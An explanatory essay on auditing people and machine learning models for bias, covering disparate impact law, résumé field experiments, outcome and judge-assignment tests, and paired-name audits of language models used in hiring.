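# Auditing machine learning systems for bias and the limits of explaining individual outputs

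## Bias in a group of decisions and reasons for a single one

A bias audit is a systematic test of whether a decision-maker's outcomes or errors differ between groups of people. The decision-maker may be a person, such as a recruiter, loan officer or judge, or a machine learning model. A machine learning model is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from training on past examples instead of being written by a programmer. Employers, regulators and researchers audit both people and models, usually over hundreds or thousands of cases, to find out whether groups such as women or older applicants fare worse than others.

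Explaining an individual output means finding out why one applicant, borrower or defendant got a particular result, which is a different task from auditing a group of decisions for bias. People often confuse the two, because anyone turned down by a biased process will naturally assume that bias was the reason. Sometimes it was, but quite often nobody can establish whether it was, even with excellent evidence about the process as a whole.

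People can give reasons for each of their decisions without seeing a bias across them. A recruiter, for example, can give a sincere reason for every rejection and never notice that the reasons come up more often for one group. So being able to give reasons isn't enough to support the common claim that people can see and correct their own biases while opaque models can do neither. Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues defended something close to the first part of that claim in 2016, when they wrote that "human decision-makers can in principle articulate their rationale when queried" and contrasted this with algorithms (quoted in Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, 2018).

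Zerilli and colleagues reject the contrast between human and machine decisions. They argue that much human judgement rests on hunches and impressions that people cannot report, and that people invent reasons afterwards, so critics of opaque models hold the models to a standard that humans do not meet. The economist Mullainathan (2019), in the column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, disputes the common claim that bias is harder to correct in algorithms. Mullainathan describes building a prototype that would remove a racial bias from a health-care algorithm, and notes that implicit bias training for people has a modest effect at best. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, grant that algorithms are opaque, even mathematically, but argue that they can make discrimination easier to prove if the right legal requirements are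 in place.

The parts of the claim need separate tests, because a person might see their own bias and fail to correct it, while engineers might correct a bias in a model that cannot examine itself.

### What "bias" means

"Bias" is an accusation in everyday speech, but statisticians use it as a description. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define it neutrally as deviation from a standard, so whether something is biased depends on the standard used. They point out that women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Measured against the whole population, both occupations show a statistical bias. Judging whether either figure reflects a wrong requires a moral standard for how jobs ought to be distributed and facts about how people came to hold them.

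The standards can also conflict. Developers who think the present distribution of health care is unjust might deliberately train a model for allocating care on data that depart from present facts. The model would then be biased by a statistical standard, and Danks and London observe that the developers biased it to meet a moral standard.

From here on, "bias" means a systematic shift in decisions caused by or associated with an attribute. Whether the shift is unfair is a separate question. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) makes the same distinction, using "bias" for a fact about a system and "fairness" for the moral or legal judgement on it. Because a bias is systematic, a single decision looked at alone cannot show one, though it may be one of the decisions that a bias shifted.

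A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, whose use in decisions the law restricts. A proxy is an input, such as a postcode or a college, that carries information about a protected attribute.

### Different treatment and unequal outcomes

US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating a person less favourably because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact is using a rule that appears neutral but disproportionately excludes a protected group, when the employer cannot justify the rule by the needs of the job.

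A court can find a hiring test discriminatory without proof of intent, as happened with the New York City Fire Department's written exams. Every applicant took the same exams, in 1999 and 2002. According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the lawsuit, a federal judge found in 2009 that the exams screened out Black and Hispanic applicants at a significantly higher rate than white ones, and that they did not predict who would do the job best. Those findings were enough to make the city liable. In 2010 the judge also found that the city had discriminated on purpose, but an appeals court overturned that finding in 2013 and sent the question to trial. Its decision did not affect the money and job offers for the applicants.

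Federal agencies have recently retreated from disparate impact. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines. The distinction between disparate impact and disparate treatment is still useful for describing models. Even if developers delete race from a model's inputs, a postcode can act as a proxy for race and reproduce much of the gap in outcomes. Conversely, a decision-maker can treat individuals differently because of race, some better and some worse, and still produce equal rates for every group.

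### How a model can be readable and opaque

Some models are opaque because their owners keep them secret. An outside auditor then has at most black-box access, meaning that the auditor can send inputs to the model and see its outputs but cannot look inside. Giving the auditor the model's files would solve this problem, but secrecy is not the only cause of opacity.

It would not, at least for neural networks, the type of model behind most recent AI. A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sum through a simple function and repeats this through many layers. Training adjusts the weights, step by step, to reduce the error on past examples. The procedure is well understood, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that beginners in machine learning often have to program it themselves. Anyone with the files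 can read every weight in the finished model and recompute any output exactly.

Someone who reads those weights still lacks an account of what they amount to. An ordinary linear regression gives each named variable one coefficient, such as the amount added for each year of experience or each point on a test, so people can read the rule directly from the coefficients. In a network with billions of weights, no single weight represents how much experience counts. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, calls such a network fully transparent in a mathematical sense yet largely unintelligible, because people cannot in general translate its arithmetic into the terms of its subject. Duede borrows a distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. A system is algorithmically transparent if people can establish which high-level rule takes it from input to output, and structurally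 transparent if they can see how its parts carry out that rule. On this view, trained networks are neither.

Designers are not much better placed than outsiders to understand a network. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that people with full access to the training process may still not understand how the network learns, so access alone cannot solve the problem. The network's numbers are complete and readable, though, and someone may yet work out part of the rule they implement.

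The same obstacle applies to human decisions. Zerilli and colleagues point out that people who give reasons for a decision are not revealing the cognitive process that led to it. Nobody can read the state of a recruiter's brain, even as a list of unintelligible numbers.

### A gap of 30 people

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, and the two groups are equally qualified.

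| Group | Applicants | Selected | Rejected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 150 | 350 | 30% |
| B | 500 | 120 | 380 | 24% |

If the employer had selected members of group B at group A's rate, it would have selected 150 of them, 30 more than it did. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Here it is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80, exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb in US employment law.

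The six-point gap is evidence about the process. If the employer's underlying rate were the same for both groups, about 27%, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates would be √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/500 + 1/500)), or roughly 2.8 percentage points. A gap of six points or more, in either direction, would then occur by chance about 3% of the time. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 11.5 points, or 3 to 57 people in 500 applicants.

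It is tempting to go further and say that bias changed 30 decisions. That reading needs several assumptions:

- **The groups are equally qualified in the way that matters.** Equal averages are not enough. If the employer sets a high bar and group A's scores are more spread out, more of group A will clear it even with the same average.
- **Group A's 30% is the rate that group B would have had without the bias.** If the employer had exactly 270 places to fill, equal rates would have meant 135 from each group. Then 15 members of group B lost a place and 15 members of group A gained one.
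- **Chance played no part in the gap.**
- **No decisions in group B changed in the other direction.**

People tend to overlook the last of these, and it makes the biggest difference. Suppose the other three hold. Let *L* be the number of group B members who lost a place because of the bias and *G* the number who gained one. Without the bias 150 would have got in, and 120 did, so 150 − *L* + *G* = 120, and *L* − *G* = 30. The table fixes only this difference. Perhaps 30 people lost a place and nobody gained one, or 50 lost and 20 gained, which could happen if a recruiter marks group B down for most posts but up for the few that fit a stereotype. At the extreme, all 150 who should have got in lost their places, and 120 other members of group B took them.

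For a randomly chosen member of the 380 rejected from group B, the probability that the employer would have chosen this person without the bias is *L*/380. That is about 8% if *L* is 30 and about 39% if *L* is 150, and the table is compatible with both. Each figure is also an average over people who narrowly missed and people who never had a chance, and the table doesn't show who is who. Even if the table showed no gap, bias could still have changed individual decisions, since 40 losses and 40 gains would change 80 decisions and leave the rates equal. This is one reason for the warning in the textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* against treating a passed fairness test as a certificate that the system is fair.

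Courts have faced this problem. In the New York case, the court found that the city would have hired 293 more Black and Hispanic firefighters but for the exams. It also found 995 people eligible for compensation as applicants the city never hired. The Department of Justice told them it was "impossible to know which" of them would have got the job. The parties therefore agreed to calculate what 293 firefighters would have earned and divide it among all 995, with adjustments for what each had earned elsewhere.

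In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a statistical pattern across many cases could prove discrimination in a single one. McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. In one of the study's models, which accounted for 39 nonracial variables, a death sentence was 4.3 times as likely when the victim was white as when the victim was Black. The Court ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four. The majority held that he had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with discriminatory purpose, and that he had offered no evidence specific to his case. The opinion acknowledged that the Court accepts statistics as proof in employment cases and in challenges to jury selection.

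The rulings rest on different laws, but they also involve different remedies. A court can divide money among 995 people without knowing which of them lost a job, but it must either set aside a death sentence or let it stand. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, see a general mismatch in which "scientists generalize while courts particularize".

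### Three questions about one decision

Someone who wants the reasons for a single rejection could be asking any of three things:

1. Which inputs mattered?
2. What change would have altered the decision?
3. What computation produced it?

If a model's rule is simple enough, one formula shows how it computed a result, how much each input contributed and what changes would have reversed the result. For example, a model might give 4 points for each year of experience and 1 point for each mark on a skills test, subtract 6 points for a career break of more than a year, and select anyone with 60 or more. For an applicant with five years' experience, a test mark of 42 and a long career break, the model computes 20 + 42 − 6 = 56 and compares it with 60, and the employer rejects the application. The inputs contributed 20, 42 and −6 points. No career break, one more year of experience or four more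 marks on the test would each have reversed the result.

Even here, the answers do not settle whether the decision was biased. If career breaks are more common among women, they are a proxy for sex, even though the model applies the same formula to everybody. Somebody still has to decide whether it is fair for the model to count career breaks.

With a neural network, we can know which change would reverse a decision without knowing how the network computed it. Two networks with quite different internals might both reject this applicant and both accept the same application without the career break. Scoring each input has a similar limit, because the scores can rank the test mark above the career break without showing how the network combined them.

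The same questions apply to a human recruiter, but the obstacles are different. A recruiter can say which inputs mattered but may be wrong. If an auditor removes the career break from an application and shows it to the recruiter again, the second judgement will not be independent, because the recruiter remembers the first. By contrast, anyone with black-box access to a model can run this test many times.

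## How human decision-makers are tested for bias

Because recruiters remember the applications they have already judged, researchers spread the comparison over many employers. They send out similar applications with randomly assigned names and count the replies.

Earlier tests used people instead of paper applications. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain for cars at about 150 dealerships. The testers followed a script, wore similar clothes and arrived in similar rented cars. *Testing discrimination in practice* reports that Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. Paper applications avoid two problems with such tests. Critics point out that two people differ in ways no script removes. Testers also know the purpose of the study and may, even unintentionally, behave in a way that produces the result they expect.

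### Applications with different names

A paired test compares decisions on two cases that are identical except for one signal, usually a name. Researchers can only approximate this with human employers, since identical résumés from two people would look suspicious. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually with two stronger and two weaker résumés, all different. One stronger and one weaker résumé carried distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other two carried distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington. The résumés sent to each employer therefore differed in more than the name, but the researchers assigned the names at random, so the other differences evened out over 4,870 résumés.

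Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Better credentials also helped Black applicants less. With white names, the callback rate rose from 8.5% for weaker résumés to 10.8% for stronger ones, but with Black names it rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, which could be due to chance.

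Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger experiment on 108 companies, nearly all of them in the Fortune 500 or owned by a Fortune 500 company. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and aimed to send four pairs of applications for each job. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They recorded whether the employer tried to contact each applicant within 30 days.

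| Experiment | Applications | Contacted, white names | Contacted, Black names | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston and Chicago | 4,870 | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 points | 0.67 |
| 108 large firms | 83,643 | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 points | 0.92 |

The headline gap of 2.1 percentage points in the larger experiment comes from a regression that controls for region, timing and the other details on the application. The simple difference between the unrounded rates is 2.0 points. Some later work gives the gap as 1.6 points, but in the paper that number is one estimate of how widely the gap varies from firm to firm.

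White names got 50% more callbacks in the first experiment and 9% more in the second. Much of this difference arises because the overall contact rate roughly tripled, while the gap in percentage points shrank by about a third. The second experiment's impact ratio of 0.92 would comfortably pass the four-fifths rule of thumb, even though its gap of 2.1 points is far too large to put down to chance in a sample that size.

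### How the gap was spread among firms

The racial gap in contact rates varied widely between companies. Kline and colleagues estimate that the fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the fifth with the smallest gaps for less than 5%. Across firms, the gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, almost as large as the average gap.

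Employers contacted men and women at almost exactly the same rate overall, because firms that favoured men offset firms that favoured women. Clothing shops, for example, contacted women more often, by an estimated 6 percentage points. Across firms, the gap between the contact rates for men and women had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

Picking out individual firms is harder, since among 108 firms a few will look bad by luck. For each firm, Kline and colleagues calculated how often a firm with no racial gap would produce a result at least as bad. Firms with no gap should have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the number of high values limits how many such firms there can be, in this case to 39% of the total, or about 42. They flagged 23 firms, whose values were all 0.026 or lower. About one of 42 firms without a gap would have a value that low by chance (42 × 0.026 ≈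 1.1), so roughly one of the 23 is probably there by mistake, though nobody can tell from the experiment which one.

A firm's gap is an average over jobs. A gap of 2 points could mean that every hiring manager favours white names by 2 points, or that one in ten favours them by 20. If *m* is the average gap and *s* is the standard deviation of the gap between jobs, the share of jobs that discriminate must be at least *m*² / (*m*² + *s*²). Across the whole experiment, *m* was 2.0 points and *s* was 7.3, which gives a minimum of 4 / (4 + 53.3), or 7%. At the 23 flagged firms, the minimum was 20%. The true shares could be a good deal higher.

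### Comparing how the selected people turn out

An auditor who has a lender's or employer's past decisions but can't run an experiment may try an outcome test, which compares how well the people selected from each group later perform. If women who get loans default less often than men who do, the lender seems to have held women to a higher standard.

The reasoning sounds right and is wrong. Suppose that a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is 15% or less, regardless of sex, and that these are the people it approves:

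| Risk of default | Women approved | Men approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 20 |
| 15% | 20 | 80 |
| Expected defaults | 7 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

Approved women defaulted about half as often as approved men, even though the lender held both to the same standard. This happened because most of the approved women were far from the cutoff. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality, because the average includes people whose approval was not a close decision.

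The outcome test can even suggest bias against the wrong group. If 20 more women and 20 more men apply, each with a 25% risk of default, and the lender approves the women and turns down the men, the expected default rate rises to 10% for women (12 out of 120) and stays at 13% for men. The test still suggests that the lender was harder on women, although the lender was harder on men.

Testing for bias requires knowing how people near the cutoff turn out, but those people cannot be identified from the approvals alone. A more elaborate method, the threshold test, uses additional information about the applicants to estimate the cutoff for each group. It relies on a statistical model of how risk varies within each group, so errors in that model can make the estimates wrong.

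Bias is also hard to test for because nobody learns whether a person who was refused a loan would have repaid it, or whether a rejected candidate would have done the job well. An auditor can count the bad loans but not the good borrowers whom the lender turned away, and an applicant alleging bias cares about these wrongful rejections. The lender could estimate how many there are by approving a random sample of applicants regardless of risk, but *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that such experiments are rare and raise ethical concerns.

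### Judges who receive cases at random

Researchers can find the close decisions in courts that assign cases to judges at random, or nearly so, because every judge gets a similar mix of defendants. If one group of judges releases more people before trial than another, the difference comes from the judges, and the extra people released are the ones on whom the judges disagree.

Suppose that strict and lenient judges each see 100 white and 100 Black defendants, and that "failed" means the defendant missed court or committed a new offence:

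| Defendants | Strict judges | Lenient judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 released, 8 failed | 70 released, 12 failed | 10 released, 4 failed |
| Black | 50 released, 8 failed | 60 released, 10 failed | 10 released, 2 failed |

An ordinary outcome test shows little sign of bias here, since about 15% of released white defendants and about 16% of released Black defendants failed. But among the borderline defendants, whom only the lenient judges released, 40% of the white defendants and 20% of the Black defendants failed. The judges were taking bigger risks on white defendants, so they held Black defendants to a stricter standard.

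The calculation assumes that lenient judges would release everyone whom strict judges release. If a generally lenient judge is strict on drug charges, the subtraction no longer isolates the borderline cases. Like any group figure, the result doesn't show which defendants the stricter standard affected.

The assignment of cases also has to be truly random. The order of cases wasn't random in a study by Shai Danziger and colleagues that became famous as evidence that hungry judges are harsh. They reported that the share of parole rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to nearly zero during each session, then recovered after a food break. A follow-up found that prisoners without a lawyer, who win much less often, came last in each session.

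Outside events that have no connection with the cases are safer tests of bias. Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave sentences 7% longer on average in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. The increase was greater for Black defendants, and it came entirely from judges who had been undergraduates at that university. Those judges are unlikely to have given the loss as a reason for their sentences.

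### A model as a stand-in for the person

Another approach uses machine learning to measure bias in people. A model trained on someone's past decisions tends to reproduce that person's biases, and auditors can then run it on cases the person never saw.

*Using machine bias to measure human bias* (Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) applies this approach where correct answers are scarce. For example, an employer might ask a panel of senior recruiters to assess a small set of candidates without time pressure, and treat the panel's verdicts as the standard. The recruiters being tested need not have judged the same candidates. The method adjusts the models for bias introduced by training, so that any remaining bias should come from the human decisions, and then estimates whether a recruiter's errors fall more heavily on one group. This is more informative than comparing selection rates,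 because a recruiter could meet a quota by picking weak candidates from the minority group. But if the panel shares the recruiters' bias, the comparison will miss it.

Yu and Xi (2021), in *A Pilot Study on Detecting Unfairness in Human Decisions*, tested a similar idea by planting a bias in data. They took five datasets whose labels recorded facts, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, and switched some labels to favour one group. They then trained models on the altered data and checked them against the correct labels. This method detected the bias every time when they switched 40% of the eligible labels, but in only two datasets when they switched 10%. Real decisions are harder to test because an employer's records contain only the possibly biased decisions, with no labels known to be correct. Yu and Xi say the method isn't ready for real use.

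### What a few replies say about one employer

Researchers can send each employer only a few test applications before the job is filled or someone notices the test. Suppose an employer ignores race and calls back each applicant with a probability of one half. If two white and two Black applicants apply, the employer will call both white applicants and neither Black applicant 1 time in 16. In an experiment with a thousand such employers, about 60 would appear to discriminate against Black applicants.

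How strongly an employer's replies suggest discrimination depends on how common discrimination is among employers in general. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) estimated this from whole experiments, then used the estimate to assess particular jobs. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, they estimated that employers discriminated against Black applicants in at least 13% of jobs. The share was at least 58% among jobs where the employer called back one white applicant and no Black applicants, and at least 72% where the employer called back two white applicants and no Black applicants.

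Those figures are high enough to justify an investigation, but they depend on the statistical assumptions. Using data from a later experiment by John Nunley and colleagues, Kline and Walters estimated that the share for the two-to-none pattern was at least 85%. A simpler model of the same data, which assumed that jobs either discriminate to a fixed degree or not at all, gave an estimate of 62%.

Sending more applications to each job helps, but only to a limited extent. Under the simpler model, a regulator who sent ten applications to each job and investigated only where the probability of discrimination reached 80% would wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2% of innocent employers, but would catch only about 7.5% of guilty ones. Sending hundreds of applications to one job would probably overwhelm the employer, and the replies would then mean little.

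### What a name tells an employer

These experiments use names to signal race, but an employer may also infer from a name that the applicant grew up poor, or may prefer familiar names. Some employers may not notice the name, in which case the measured gap understates the response of those who do. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in public places in Chicago what they inferred from each name, and dropped names like Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in birth records but were not recognised as such by many people.

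They also used birth records to look up the typical education of mothers who gave their children each name, and found it had little relationship with callbacks. An address in a wealthy neighbourhood helped Black applicants no more than white ones, though it should have helped them more if employers took Black names as a sign of poverty. In the larger experiment, Kline and colleagues found no detectable difference between first names within each combination of race and sex.

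This is decent evidence that the social standing of particular names doesn't drive the gap. It can't rule out that some employers assume all Black applicants come from poorer families, because those employers would treat every Black name alike. Kline and Walters expect that a court would regard such reasoning as a pretext for racial discrimination, but the measurement problem remains. The experiments also don't show how employers treat the many Black applicants who don't have distinctively Black names.

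Testing the effect of hiding names doesn't require knowing what the names signal. A journal editor, for instance, can choose at random which papers go to referees without the authors' names, then compare how women's papers fare with and without names. The difference shows how hiding names affects real authors.

### From a firm's pattern to one rejection

A large experiment can show that a firm treats applicants differently by perceived race, at least at first contact. It can miss bias that appears only at interview, or only among applicants more qualified than the fictitious ones. Kline and colleagues think it is unclear whether such evidence alone could win a disparate treatment case, but they suggest it could help regulators decide which firms to investigate.

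A firm can be shown beyond reasonable doubt to discriminate without it being clear whether a particular applicant would have got a reply under a different name, and most of those it rejected may have heard nothing either way. In the larger experiment, about 770 of every 1,000 applications with Black names got no reply. If race never worked in a Black applicant's favour, the gap of 2 points means that about 20 of those 770, or fewer than 3%, would have got a reply under a white name. At the firm with the largest gap, the best estimate was about 8 points. If that firm contacted Black applicants at the average rate of 23%, about 8 in every 77 of their unanswered applications, or roughly 10%, would have got a reply under a white name.

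The experiment can't give a figure for a particular candidate, because no fictitious applicant had that person's résumé. Even within the experiment, when an employer replies to only one applicant in a pair, the reason could be chance or the other differences between the applications.

In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that proof of a discriminatory pattern supports an inference that any particular employment decision in the same period was part of that pattern. The employer can then try to show that it rejected a particular applicant for a lawful reason, but its evidence may be little more than the recruiter's own account.

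## Testing a model for bias with paired applications

An auditor who can send requests to a model can resubmit a rejected application under a different name, and the first submission will not affect the second result. This test helps explain one applicant's result, and repeating it for thousands of applications is a bias audit. The two applications in a pair can be identical except for the name, unlike the résumés in the field experiments.

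Kleinberg and colleagues base a legal argument on paired tests. A court hearing a discrimination case has to find out which rule an employer used to screen applicants, and why, but the employer may lie or not know. Even if nobody can understand an algorithm's code, an auditor can run it on any candidate's application, change one characteristic, and check whether the decision changes.

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, a program that scores applicants, from the trainer, a program that produces the screener from past data. People choose the outcome the trainer should predict, the inputs it may use, the data it runs on, and how it runs. Any discrimination by the screener must come from those choices, they argue, so an auditor can trace a gap between groups to one of them or conclude that it reflects disadvantages from outside the process. Suppose a firm trains a screener to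 predict managers' ratings, and the managers underrate women. An auditor with the firm's data could train a second screener to predict sales instead and see how much of the gap disappears.

None of this works unless the firm has kept the materials. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want the law to make firms store the training data and every other component, and open them to examination and experiment. Outsiders could then rerun the training, which would expose a firm that had deliberately built a poor predictor to hurt one group. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) set the same condition in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*.

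They had in mind a program that a firm trains on its own kind of data to predict one outcome. A language model, by contrast, is a neural network trained on a huge collection of text to continue a passage, then trained further to follow instructions. A firm that screens applicants with one writes the instructions, but it didn't choose the training data or the goal of the training, and it usually can't inspect either, so it has to test for bias by experimenting on the finished model.

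### Fourteen models and one test

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the large field experiment by Kline and colleagues to 14 language models from eight providers. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, for a total of 24,024 pairs. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers gave each model one profile at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and reply with one word, yes or no, on whether to call the candidate back.

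They set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At zero, the model always picks the word it scores highest, so the same request should always get the same reply.

In a discordant pair, the two candidates receive different decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, produced 1,396 discordant pairs. In 953 of them the decision was yes for the white name and no for the Black name, and in 443 it was the reverse. The other pairs don't affect the gap, because both candidates got the same decision. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

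McNemar's test shows whether such a split could be luck. If the names made no systematic difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and about 698 of the 1,396 would go each way. With *b* for the larger count here and *c* for the smaller, the test statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

The 1 is a small correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 practically rules out chance. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs share each advertisement. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole advertisements, and got a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 2.4 points.

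That is about the same gap that Kline and colleagues found among large employers. But because GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, the impact ratio is about 0.98, and an auditor who looked only at that ratio would see almost no disparity. Yet the model rejected candidates with Black names roughly a quarter more often than those with white names.

The later models behaved differently. These are six of the 14:

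| Model | Released | White yes, Black no | Black yes, white no | Gap in favour of white names | Discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.12 points | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
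| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% |

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap, although two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models at once. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models that Gao and colleagues tested for this favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

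A paired test of a model shows how many decisions changed in each direction, whereas an employer's selection rates show only the net difference. GPT-oss-120b has no detectable racial gap (its McNemar statistic is only about 0.5), but it gave different answers to the two names in 11.7% of pairs, twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo.

Some of those changes may have nothing to do with race. A model may respond to a particular name, and in practice the same request can get different replies even at temperature zero. An auditor can measure this noise by repeating identical requests, but has to compare spreads across the same number of scores. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in an earlier draft, which compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs and took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as a sign of substantial bias.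 Even with no bias, the expected ratio is about 2.25, because the highest and lowest of six random scores tend to lie further apart than two random scores do.

### How solid the reversal is

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed between generations of models, and suggest that companies' later training methods caused the reversal. Thirteen models provide decent evidence about recent bias, but the evidence about earlier bias comes from GPT-3.5-turbo alone, the only 2023 model in the sample. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists an earlier audit by Alex Tamkin and colleagues in which Claude 2.0, also from 2023, favoured women and minorities. So the difference may be between GPT-3.5-turbo and the other models, rather than between 2023 and later years. Gao and colleagues also did not test the suggested cause by comparing the same model before and after the later training.

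The test format also limits the result. Models such as GPT-5.4-mini can write out hidden reasoning before they answer. Gao and colleagues switched the reasoning off and asked for a single word, but an employer might well leave it on.

### Thirty-six comparisons and no clear gap

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) set out to test a different reversal, which Lukk had found between rating and ranking. Lukk had 14 models assess requests for charitable aid. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, those with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with white names. When the models ranked requests side by side, those with Asian names came 0.067 places lower than those with white names. If this reversal were general, an auditor could find bias in either direction by choosing the format.

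Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same pattern in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each field, they put each of 12 fictitious profiles under 40 different names. The models rated one application, made a yes-or-no decision on it, or ranked four applications with ties allowed. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, testing four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones, and women's names against men's) in each of the three fields and three response formats.

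Even without any bias, 36 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level would produce nearly two false positives on average, so Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, no comparison showed a statistically significant difference. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extended at most half a point in either direction.

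A study can also find nothing because it is too insensitive. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the rankings of emergency patients and ran their usual analysis:

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |

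The method reliably finds large planted disparities. For the two smaller ones, the estimates are close to the planted values, but the intervals include zero. The effects Lukk reported are about that small, so the planted disparities can't show whether an effect of that size is present.

A better method is an equivalence test, in which the researcher names in advance the smallest effect that would matter, called the margin, and then checks whether the data exclude an effect that large. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's figures as the margins. Their first set of hiring rankings was too imprecise, so they collected 3,000 more after seeing the first result, which they disclose. The combined data exclude a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places (about one place lost every 19 rankings), which is below the margin of 0.067.

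In the other two fields, though, the study could have missed a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's, because the smallest penalties it could reliably detect were 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in the sorting of patients. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties, and they accept that the reversal might appear when models must rank every applicant without ties.

In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, Black names were rated 0.047 points higher than white ones, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The difference is in the same direction as the one Lukk found and about half the size. It failed the correction for multiple tests, but Vohra and Ravikiran decline to call it zero, and it seems fairer to describe it as a small, poorly measured advantage than as no effect.

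### The order of the list

Being listed first helped an applicant about as much as any demographic signal in the study. First-listed applicants ranked 0.11 places higher, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure that the order effect was really larger. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) reports a similar result with 210 résumés and four models. Names made little or no difference, but when a model compared two résumés, their order significantly changed which one it chose.

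If a model favors the application listed first, an auditor who always puts the white-sounding name first will mistake that preference for racial bias. Rotating the order prevents this mistake in an audit, but an employer who lists candidates alphabetically may be giving an advantage to those whose surnames come early in the alphabet.

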